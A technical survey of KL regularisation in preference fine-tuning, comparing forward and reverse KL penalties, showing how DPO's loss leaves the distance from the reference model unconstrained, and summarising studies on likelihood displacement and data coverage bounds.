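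Fix a prompt and drop the terms that don't depend on the policy. What remains is Σ π(y) · r(y) + β · Σ π_ref(y) · log π(y). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave this sum unchanged. The value of a little extra probability, r(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y), must therefore be the same number λ for every response. Solving for π gives

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

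Here λ must be larger than the highest reward, and exactly one such value makes the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues derive this formula, as do Zhang and Ba. In general one has to find λ numerically.

The table compares the optimal policies for the reference above when A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Reverse penalty, β = 5 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
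| Forward penalty, β = 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Reverse penalty, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Forward penalty, β = 1 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Reverse penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Forward penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

With a strong penalty, the direction of the KL hardly matters. But at β = 1, where λ is 3.017, the forward penalty gives the rare response C a probability of 59%, compared with 10% under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.2, the reverse penalty instead gives the more concentrated policy.

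Part of the difference at β = 1 comes from the two penalties having different strengths. A reverse penalty with β = 0.46 also puts 59% on C, but it leaves only 4% on A, while the forward penalty leaves 17%. The forward penalty therefore does more to preserve responses that the reference often gives, even when their reward is low.

Under the forward penalty, a response whose reward is g below the highest keeps at least β/(β + g) of its reference probability. This holds because λ is at most β above the highest reward. If λ were larger, every response would end up below its reference probability, and the total would be less than one. Under the reverse penalty, the bound is exp(−g/β). For A at β = 0.2, the forward bound is 6% and the reverse bound is 0.00003%. Giving a common response zero probability would make the forward KL infinite, because it averages over the reference model's responses.

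The two directions penalize new responses very differently. Suppose the policy moves half of its probability onto a response that the reference produces once in 10^20 attempts, and scales everything else down by half. The reverse KL is about 22 nats, while the forward KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, no matter how rare the response was. The forward KL is small because it measures how much probability the old responses lose, and where that probability goes has almost no effect on it.

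GX-Chen and colleagues also work out the extreme case where the reference never produces the best response. If A and B each had a reference probability of one half and C, the best response, had zero, the forward optimum at β = 1 would put 58% on C. The reverse optimum would put zero probability on C, because any positive amount makes the penalty infinite. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but 10^-20 is not unusual for a long response.

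Whether this freedom is useful depends on the reward. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) recommends the forward KL because it lets the policy reach high-reward regions that the base model makes unlikely. This is attractive when a program checks the answers, but a learned reward model may give a high score to an unlikely response that is nonsense. In the example with a rare response, a scoring error of about 1.4β is enough to make moving probability to that response worthwhile under the forward penalty, compared with about 45β under the reverse penalty.

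Changing the direction of the penalty is also equivalent to changing the rewards. Zhang and Ba show that the forward optimum for a reward r is the reverse optimum for a reward of −β log(λ − r), plus a constant. This transformation keeps the order of the rewards but widens the gaps between the highest ones. In the toy example at β = 1, the forward penalty with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 has the same optimum as the reverse penalty with rewards of 0, 0.40 and 5.18. Since λ depends on the prompt, no single transformation works for a whole dataset.

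### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

In the textbook illustration, the target has two equal peaks, or modes, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is a single bell curve. The forward KL becomes large when the model misses something in the target, so the forward fit covers both peaks. It matches the target's mean and variance, which gives it a standard deviation of 3.2 and centres it at 0, where the target has almost no probability. The reverse KL becomes large when the model produces something that the target makes very unlikely, so the reverse fit settles on one peak and misses the other.

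The bell curve can only approximate the two-peaked target because it has one peak. When GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, minimizing either direction of the KL recovered both peaks.

A flexible model can still behave differently before training is complete, which is the central theoretical point of Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. For a policy with one adjustable score per response, they compared single gradient steps towards a target. A forward-KL step changes each score in proportion to the target probability minus the current one. A reverse-KL step multiplies the change by the response's current probability:

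Forward: π*(y) − π(y)

Reverse: π(y) · [log(π*(y)/π(y)) + KL(π‖π*)]

Suppose two equally good responses should each have a probability of 45%, but the policy currently produces them 10% and 1% of the time. The forward step raises their scores by 0.35 and 0.44 times the learning rate, so the rarer response gets the larger push. The reverse step raises them by 0.33 and 0.06 times the learning rate, so the more common response gets the larger push, even though both have the same target. Tajwar and colleagues prove several results of this kind, including that the reverse KL can shift probability more aggressively than the forward KL between responses with the same current probability but different targets.

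This speed has a drawback. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives the same gradient for distillation and points out that it vanishes when the student almost never produces a token that the teacher prefers. The forward-KL gradient does not vanish in this case, which may help explain why the forward KL worked better in the paper's experiments when useful teaching was limited to the early tokens.

### Tajwar and colleagues' experiments

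Tajwar and colleagues used this distinction to organise preference fine-tuning methods. They asked whether each method samples from the current policy and whether it has a "negative gradient", meaning it actively lowers the probability of some responses.

| Methods | Samples from the current policy | Negative gradient | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE | Yes | Yes | Mode-seeking |
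| DPO, IPO | No | Yes | Mode-seeking |
| Repeated filtering (ReST), online RWR, online best-of-N | Yes | No | Mode-seeking |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses, offline RWR, offline best-of-N | No | No | Mode-covering |

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, IPO is related to DPO but uses a squared loss, and best-of-N trains on the highest-scoring of N responses. Tajwar and colleagues also noted whether a method makes several updates on the same samples, as PPO does and REINFORCE does not.

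The classifications rest on different kinds of proof. Tajwar and colleagues show that methods that sample from the policy minimise a regularised reverse KL to the optimal policy, and that offline weighted likelihood minimises a forward KL. They acknowledge that DPO and IPO do not optimise the reverse KL, but prove that, for a suitable dataset, a negative gradient widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses at least as much as likelihood training alone. The negative gradient also makes the preferred responses more likely if raising their probability doesn't tend to raise that of the rejected ones. Two responses with similar wording will often violate this condition. Calling DPO mode-seeking therefore describes how it moves probability, and does not mean that it controls a reverse KL.

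Their first experiments used an artificial task with responses of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The best responses were unlikely under the reference model in one version of the task and likely in another. With a fixed budget of samples, online best-of-N learned better from frequent small batches than from infrequent large ones. Large batches hurt much less when the best responses were already likely.

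They then trained language models with artificial rewards based on length, using a reward model learned from preference pairs. In the "Min Length" task, shorter was always better. In "Mode Length", the ideal was the dataset's average length of 203. "Skew Length" also rewarded short responses, but 95% of the responses in its preference data were artificially shortened, so the data differed greatly from what the reference model produced.

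PPO collected responses in batches of 64 to 256 and used 64 per update. With batches of 256, three of every four updates therefore used responses from an older version of the policy. Smaller batches gave faster progress and better results in Min Length, and the gaps were larger in Skew Length. Batch size made little difference in Mode Length. RWR and REINFORCE showed similar patterns, apart from some instability. Both methods also reached a higher reward with fresher samples when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions.

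Reusing samples was less harmful. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Best-of-N did better with two updates per sample than with one, but too many updates made it worse. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its mechanism for ignoring responses that have become too unlike the current policy's.

They compared offline methods to study the negative gradient. On the artificial token task, IPO beat best-of-N and RWR. Adding a term to best-of-N that lowered the probability of rejected responses closed the gap to IPO, which is good evidence that the negative gradient caused the gap. DPO beat fine-tuning on preferred responses in Min Length and Skew Length, but not in Mode Length. DPO also gave larger gains on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from several models. The policy in the UltraFeedback experiment was a 7-billion-parameter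 Mistral model.

Online DPO combines the two ingredients. The current policy generates several responses, the reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. Online DPO beat offline DPO, PPO and online supervised methods in Min Length and Skew Length, but all methods performed similarly in Mode Length.

These results support sampling from the policy when good responses are rare under the reference. They are weaker evidence about the direction of the KL, because no experiment changed only that direction. The PPO runs with 64 and 256 responses had the same objective and differed only in how old their samples were. A simpler explanation for the difference between tasks is that old samples contain few of the best responses when the reference rarely produces them.

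Sampling helped most when the best responses were rare, although the theory seems to predict the opposite, since the reverse-KL gradient is weakest for rare responses. This is probably because a network generalises. Making short responses more likely also makes even shorter ones more likely, and the next batch then includes some of them. A theoretical model that gives each response an independent score doesn't capture this effect.

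### When the target has only one peak

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that loss of variety often comes from the target, so a perfect optimiser would produce it too. Under the reverse penalty, the relative probability of any two responses in the target is

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If two responses are equally likely under the reference and β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one e^100, or about 10^43, times more likely under the target, so the target effectively contains only one answer.

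If the rewards are equal, the second term disappears and the target keeps the reference's ratio at any β. For example, if the reference model uses one method fifteen times as often as another, equally correct one, so does the optimal policy. The forward optimum also keeps this ratio, because the factor β/(λ − r) is the same for responses with equal rewards. A forward penalty therefore doesn't spread probability evenly over good answers.

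A forward KL penalty does not turn training into a forward projection. The expected reward is still an average over the policy's own responses. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of the forward-penalised objective is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

They conclude that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on the direction. The toy example supports this only in part. C overtakes B when β falls below 0.51 under the reverse penalty and below 1.55 under the forward penalty. Changing β can therefore produce either ranking under either penalty, but between those two values the ranking depends on the direction. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026),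 has a more careful abstract, according to which the regulariser affects both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up always giving the same answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. But the exact optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio between the two answers, so it cannot explain any run that settled on 2. It fully explains the runs that settled on 1 only if the starting model almost always answered 1.

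The training process can itself destroy variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, in which all correct answers have the same reward, so every division of probability among them is equally good. Yet if one correct answer starts out more likely than the others, it eventually takes all the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as counteracting collapse only with careful tuning.

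The assumption that language models are flexible enough to match the target may also fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a model that writes token by token can easily learn to repeat one valid answer. Spreading probability correctly over all valid answers is harder, because the model has to coordinate its choices wherever the answers diverge. If it cannot do this without mistakes, a weak penalty favours repeating one answer.

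A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise, and that one particular answer accounts for e^-50 of the reference's valid responses. Always giving that answer incurs a penalty 50β larger than the ideal spread does. With β = 0.001, the difference is 0.05, so repetition scores higher if the varied policies that the model can actually learn make errors more than about 5% of the time. The textbook intuition about reverse KL then applies.

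GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy changes the target by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks one good response as an anchor and raises the reward of other good responses that the reference model makes less likely, so that they and the anchor have the same probability in the target. In the integer task, many runs with MARA gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

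They also tested MARA on open-ended chat prompts with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a learned reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.88 with the ordinary method that MARA modifies, 4.14 with MARA and a reverse penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and a forward penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so this is only weak evidence that the forward penalty helped.

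### Comparisons of the two directions in training

The most direct recent comparisons have conflicting results. Zhang and Ba's search agent did better with a forward penalty, but adding a term that kept its choices varied closed the gap. The forward run also kept its token choices more varied for most of training. Yao and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics and found that the reverse penalty worked better. They attribute this to the forward KL keeping the model's choices more varied than mathematics requires. Both findings fit the idea that a forward penalty preserves variety, which may help or hurt depending on the task.

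Neither result is much evidence about the exact optima. Zhang and Ba's reference moved, so there was no fixed target, and with β = 0.001 the penalty was very weak. Their forward run also used half the learning rate of the reverse run, which could explain some of the gap.

Applying the forward KL token by token to the policy's own text, as they did, also restores some protection against new responses. Moving half of the probability to a new token adds 0.69 nats to the penalty at each position where it happens, so a long unfamiliar response can incur a large penalty. A forward KL over whole responses would add 0.69 nats in total for the same shift.

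Other experiments compared the two directions for a KL term that did not involve the reference model. *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to match the way it behaves when given a suggested strategy. Forward KL averaged 52.1% on four mathematics benchmarks and reverse KL 50.9%, although reverse KL was slightly ahead on one. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked clearly better when the term kept the policy close to a modified version of itself. The modified version was only a rough guide, and forward KL let the policy depart from it more freely.

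*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tested a version of PPO with a second KL term, which kept the policy close to the recent version that had generated the samples. Using forward KL for that term made learning steadier but lowered final performance.

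## Does DPO keep the model close to the reference?

DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty, but a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee a low KL divergence in either direction. The loss compares only the two responses in each labelled pair. How much probability the policy gives to other responses depends on how the network generalises and on when training stops.

### What the loss constrains

For one pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(d), where d is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Dividing the probabilities of both responses by the same factor, however large, leaves d, and so the loss, unchanged. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes this as two unknown probabilities with a single constraint. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call it likelihood underdetermination.

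Suppose labellers compare responses A and B many times and prefer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. A third response, C, never appears in the data. With β = 1, any policy that multiplies the reference's odds of A over B by e (about 2.72) minimises the loss, as all three policies below do.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 |
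| Policy 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Policy 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Policy 3 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.77 |

Policy 1 is the RLHF target if C is exactly as good as B, but nothing in the data favours it over Policy 3.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show how little of the KL penalty survives in the loss. They change the RLHF objective so that the penalty counts only responses that appear in the dataset. Let r_out be the highest reward of any response outside the dataset, and suppose that no response in the dataset beats it. At the new optimum, each response in the dataset then satisfies

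β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − r_out − β

In the original derivation, the right-hand side is r(x, y) − β log Z(x). The two versions differ only by a constant for each prompt, which cancels, so both objectives lead to the same DPO loss. But their optimal policies can be very different. Under the modified objective, every response in the dataset falls to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. The assumption about r_out is mild, since a dataset usually contains two responses per prompt and an equally good one almost always exists outside it.

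Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting the loss in two:

−log σ(d) = −d/2 + log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))

The first term favours a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected response. The second is a regulariser, lowest at d = 0, where the policy's odds between the two responses match the reference's. It doesn't depend on which response won, so in principle one could also apply it to unlabelled responses. If it were applied to all possible pairs, only the reference policy would minimise it. DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs, so the policy can scale the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor without changing the loss on that pair.

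The coefficient β doesn't close this gap. Most datasets label each pair only once, and the loss on a single label keeps falling as d grows, so no finite d minimises it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the case where every response has its own parameter and no response appears in more than one pair. The loss then approaches its lowest value as the rejected responses lose all their probability. The preferred responses need to keep only some probability, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the dataset. β affects how quickly training approaches such a solution, but the solution is optimal for every β.

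Training normally stops long before that, and in practice β does affect how far the model moves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports experiments on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. The KL from the reference kept growing during training, and its final value clearly depended on β. Runs with a small β often gave their best summaries after only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same settings. The distance from the reference therefore depends on β, model size and training time, and β doesn't set a limit on it.

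### Accuracy on average and accuracy everywhere

The textbook equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the policy's implicit reward matches the true reward on every possible response, up to a constant for each prompt. Under that assumption, the policy is the target policy.

Song and colleagues point out that supervised learning doesn't provide this. At best it makes the error small on average over the distribution that generated the data. If the reference produces a response once in a billion attempts and its implicit reward is too high by 2, the error adds only 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the mean squared error. With β = 0.1, however, the same error multiplies the response's odds by e^20, or about 485 million. If all true rewards are equal and the other implicit rewards are right, the policy produces this response 33% of the time.

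A separate reward model can make the same mistake. But developers normally bound its scores by clipping or normalising them, whereas the log-ratio used as DPO's reward has no natural upper limit.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that the equivalence between DPO and RLHF can also fail when the network cannot represent the target policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that in this case RLHF can outperform DPO even with exact optimisation, although DPO can do better if it is the reward model that is too limited.

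### A counterexample with three responses

Song and colleagues prove the point about averages in their Proposition 4.1. If the reference fails to cover some responses, a policy can have an implicit reward that is accurate on average and still score minus infinity on the RLHF objective.

The proof uses three responses, and the reference produces only the first two. Suppose it produces each of these half the time and their rewards are equal, so the target policy is the same as the reference. Now suppose the implicit reward is 0.01 too low on both. With β = 0.1, each probability is multiplied by exp(−0.01/0.1) = 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability must go to the third response.

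| Response | Reference | Target | Policy | Error in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.452 | −0.01 |
| y₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.452 | −0.01 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | not in the data |

The mean squared error is 0.0001. The two errors are equal and cancel, so the policy also predicts the labellers' choices perfectly and its DPO loss is as low as possible. But its reverse KL is infinite, because it produces something the reference never produces.

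The example assumes more accuracy than DPO training provides. An equal error on both responses doesn't affect the loss, so the error could be larger than 0.01. At 0.1, the third response would get 63%. Song and colleagues note that their counterexample, unlike earlier ones, doesn't rely on arbitrarily large reward errors or on labellers who never disagree.

They prove a parallel result, Proposition 4.2, for IPO. IPO's squared loss sets a finite target for the gap between the two log-ratios, which keeps the gap from growing forever. In the summarisation experiments above, IPO did stay closer to the reference than DPO at the same β. But the loss still doesn't constrain the two responses' combined probability. Suppose again that the reference gives y₁ and y₂ half the time each, that labellers prefer y₁ 73% of the time, and that β is 0.1. With unlimited data, IPO's loss is lowest when y₁ is about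 ten times as likely as y₂. A policy can meet this condition with probabilities of 0.91 for y₁, 0.09 for y₂ and 0 for everything else, or with 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. The second policy has an infinite reverse KL, because it puts 0.45 on responses the reference never gives.

The forward KL is only 0.1 nats in the DPO example above, because the reference's usual responses lose just a tenth of their probability. But DPO doesn't guarantee a small forward KL either, as another construction by Song and colleagues shows. Suppose that all true rewards are equal, and that the implicit reward is exact except on one response, where it is too high by 10. If the reference gives that response once in 10,000 attempts, the mean squared error is 0.01. With β = 0.1, the policy then gives that response almost every time, and the forward KL is about 91 nats, although the reverse KL is only 9. Making the response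 rarer and its error larger can raise the forward KL without limit while the mean squared error shrinks towards zero.

All of these results describe policies that can have a low loss or a low average error. They don't show that DPO training usually produces such policies.

### When no response has zero probability

One objection to the infinite KL is that a language model's softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so a real reference gives every response some nonzero probability.

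Suppose the reference gives y₃ with probability 10⁻⁹, and the policy still gives it 9.5% of the time. Then y₃ contributes 0.095 × log(0.095/10⁻⁹), or about 1.7 nats, to the reverse KL. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.17 points of reward. Even a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ would raise the contribution only to 4.2 nats. The infinity therefore comes from setting the reference probability to exactly zero, and we can infer little from it about how bad the policy is.

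However, the error is still just as hard to detect in the data. If y₃ has the same true reward as the others, its implicit reward is wrong by about 1.8, but this adds only 3 × 10⁻⁹ to the mean squared error. A million reference responses to this prompt would have a 0.1% chance of including y₃, while 30 responses from the policy would have a 95% chance. If y₃ is about as good as the other two responses, the policy has lost very little, but if y₃ is dangerous nonsense, the policy gives dangerous nonsense one time in ten.

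Training may not actually raise the probability of such a response from 10⁻⁹ to 9.5%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested something similar with a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. The network was first fine-tuned on one preferred sequence and then trained on a single preference pair. With DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, it moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and both sequences in the pair became less likely.

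### Why both likelihoods fall

The same thing happens in large models, where DPO training often makes the preferred responses less likely along with the rejected ones. *From r to Q* (2024) explains why part of this fall is expected. Over responses drawn from the reference, the average implicit reward equals −β times the forward KL, so it starts at zero and must become negative once the policy differs from the reference. Developers often make the reference by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which are then roughly samples from it, so their average log-likelihood has to fall. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell when DPO followed such fine-tuning. Without the fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

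Song and colleagues object that it is more realistic to treat both responses in a pair as samples from the reference. The identity then implies only that their average log-likelihood falls. Even so, preferred responses can lose probability at the exact optimum. Suppose the reference gives mediocre responses 60% of the time, good ones 30% and excellent ones 10%, each kind with many possible wordings, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the target policy lowers the log-likelihood of preferred responses by 0.08 on average and that of rejected ones by 0.46. Preferred responses become less likely because a good policy should produce fewer mediocre responses, and these win 47% of all comparisons, mostly because 36% of pairs contain two of them.

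A policy can therefore improve while the likelihood of preferred responses falls, up to a point. In the summarisation experiments, GPT-4 judged the policies' summaries against human-written ones. As the likelihood of preferred responses fell, the policies' win rate first rose and then declined.

The identity doesn't explain how gradient steps make a preferred response less likely. If each response had its own independent score, a step on a single pair would always make the preferred one more likely. Its log-probability would rise in proportion to 1 − π(y⁺|x) + π(y⁻|x), which is positive. In a real network, responses share parameters, so a step that widens the gap between two responses also changes the scores of many others.

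### Where the probability goes

Song and colleagues give an example in which this sharing helps. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference produces each with probability ⅓. The reward and the policy's score before the softmax are each a weighted sum of the two features. The paper lists the reward weights as 10 and 1, but its conclusion holds only if they are 1 and 10, which gives the responses rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

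The data contain only the first two responses, so DPO learns that the second is better than the first by 4.5. Going from the second response to the third changes the features in the same way, so the trained policy also rates the third 4.5 above the second. At β = 1, the final probabilities are about 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. Both responses in the data have become much less likely, and most of the probability is now on the best response, which was not in the data.

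Song and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 responses and left the best response out of the data. Under both DPO and an online method, the preferred responses became less likely on average, while the omitted best response became more likely.

They then removed the shared features, using 500 responses with unrelated rewards and pairs that covered only half of them. DPO increased the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about those responses. This result is hard to interpret. With an independent score for every response and a uniform start, plain gradient descent would keep the average score of the covered responses constant while spreading their scores out. That would move probability towards the covered half, so the increase must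 come from some other detail of the experiment. The general point still holds, since without shared features the data could not move the policy towards the good unseen responses.

Shared features can also move the policy in the wrong direction. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

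In one experiment, researchers trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as lowercase "yes". The preferred token's probability collapsed in both cases, but the first is catastrophic because the opposite answer became more likely, while the second is benign because the answer's meaning stayed the same.

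Their theory explains the difference through the vectors that the network uses to represent tokens. A model scores each next token by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state by −1 − (−2) = 1, towards "Yes". The score of "Yes" rises by 1, while the scores of "No" and "Never" change by −1 and −2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but probability shifts to "Yes". The model extrapolates in a straight line, as in Song and colleagues' example, but here the result is the opposite of what the labellers wanted.

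Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They took prompts from a benchmark of these requests, had each model write two responses per prompt, and marked refusals as preferable to compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so those pairs only taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on test prompts. Each model had written its own training responses, so data from a different model cannot be the cause.

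To test whether similar pairs were responsible, they scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. On UltraFeedback, training on the most similar pairs caused the largest drops in the likelihood of the preferred response, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the drops. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar representations raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. This is strong evidence that similar pairs caused the drop in refusals, at least in that experiment.

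*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) emphasises that training can reach a very low loss by making the rejected response extremely unlikely, whatever happens to the preferred one. Guo and colleagues add that once the gap between the two is wide enough, the gradient almost vanishes, so training does little to raise the preferred response's probability again. These accounts are compatible with Razin and colleagues' explanation. The loss allows both likelihoods to fall, and the network's shared parameters determine whether they do and which responses become more likely.

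Displacement is probably often harmless in general chat, where many answers are acceptable and DPO has a good record. It is riskier when few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and suggests displacement as a reason.

The usual training statistics cover only responses in the dataset, so they cannot be used to distinguish the benign cases from the catastrophic ones. In the refusal experiment, the DPO loss fell as it should, and the researchers saw the damage only when they had the trained models answer the prompts again.

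## How much must the preference data cover?

No preference dataset contains everything a language model could write, so every method has to extrapolate to some responses. The risk of error depends on coverage, which theorists usually measure by the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) between the policy and the reference model. If the data were sampled from the reference model and the ratio is 100, the policy produces the response 100 times as often as it occurs in the data. Song and colleagues used coverage to argue that DPO needs much broader data than online RLHF.

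### Three kinds of coverage

Global coverage means that the density ratio is at most a constant C_glo for every prompt, response and policy. A policy could give the reference's rarest response with probability 1, so C_glo is at least one divided by the reference's probability of that response.

KL-ball coverage applies the same condition only to policies whose reverse KL from the reference is below a chosen limit. Its constant, C_KL, grows with the limit but never exceeds C_glo.

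Single-policy coverage applies the condition to one good policy, usually the target policy π*. Its constant is C*.

Suppose the reference model gives response A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%. B has a reward of 1, A and C have a reward of 0, and β = 1.

| Policies considered | Policy with the largest density ratio | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All policies | Always gives C | 1,000 |
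| Reverse KL of at most 0.5 nats | Gives C 12.7% of the time | 127 |
| The target policy only | Gives B 64% of the time | 1.6 |

If the reference never produced C, C_glo would be infinite. C would not affect the other two constants, because any policy that produced it would have an infinite reverse KL.

Global coverage is a very hard condition for a language model to meet. Ziegler and colleagues' experiments have more than 10^112 possible continuations, so at least one must have a probability below 10^-112, which puts C_glo above 10^112.

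*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also defines coverage within a forward-KL ball. This condition is hardly weaker than global coverage unless the ball is small. Because the forward KL barely penalises new responses, a ball of radius 0.69 nats has a coverage constant of at least half of C_glo.

### How reward errors reach the policy

Song and colleagues prove one guarantee for DPO and one for RLHF. Both start from an estimated reward r̂, which is the reward model's score in RLHF and the implicit reward in DPO. Let ε be the average squared error of r̂ over the reference's responses. Both guarantees require the trained policy π̂ to be the exact optimum of the penalised objective with r̂ in place of the true reward r. This is true by construction for DPO, because the implicit reward is computed from the policy itself, but for RLHF it depends on the assumption that reinforcement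 learning works perfectly.

The quantity to bound is the shortfall, J(π*) − J(π̂). Writing Ĵ for the objective with the estimated reward, we can split the shortfall into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle part is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy under Ĵ. In each of the other two, the KL penalties cancel. That leaves

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r]

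Underrating the target's responses and overrating its own therefore both make the policy worse. But these errors are averaged over responses from π* and π̂, whereas ε is averaged over responses from the reference.

The density ratio connects the two. Draw y₁ from π* and y₂ from π̂, and let e be the error in the estimated reward gap between them. If neither policy gives any response more than C times as often as the reference does, each pair is at most C² times as likely as it would be under the reference:

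E_{π*,π̂}[e²] ≤ C² · E_{ref,ref}[e²]

Taking square roots gives a shortfall of order C·√ε. In the table's example, overrating response C by 2 adds 0.004 to the mean squared error under the reference, but 0.51 under the policy that gives response C 12.7% of the time.

This step is looser than it needs to be. Applying the density ratio to one response at a time gives a shortfall of order √(C·ε), in line with a lemma in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). The improvement helps DPO and RLHF equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

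The comparison depends on which policies C has to cover. DPO might return any policy, so Theorem 4.1 of Song and colleagues uses global coverage and gives a shortfall of order C_glo·√ε. They also call global coverage necessary, because of the counterexample in which DPO produces a response that the reference never produces.

For RLHF, they first prove that the policy stays within a KL ball, provided that the reward model's scores lie between −R' and R'. By the formula for the optimum, log(π̂/π_ref) = r̂/β − log Z. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

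KL(π̂‖π_ref) = E_π̂[r̂]/β − log Z

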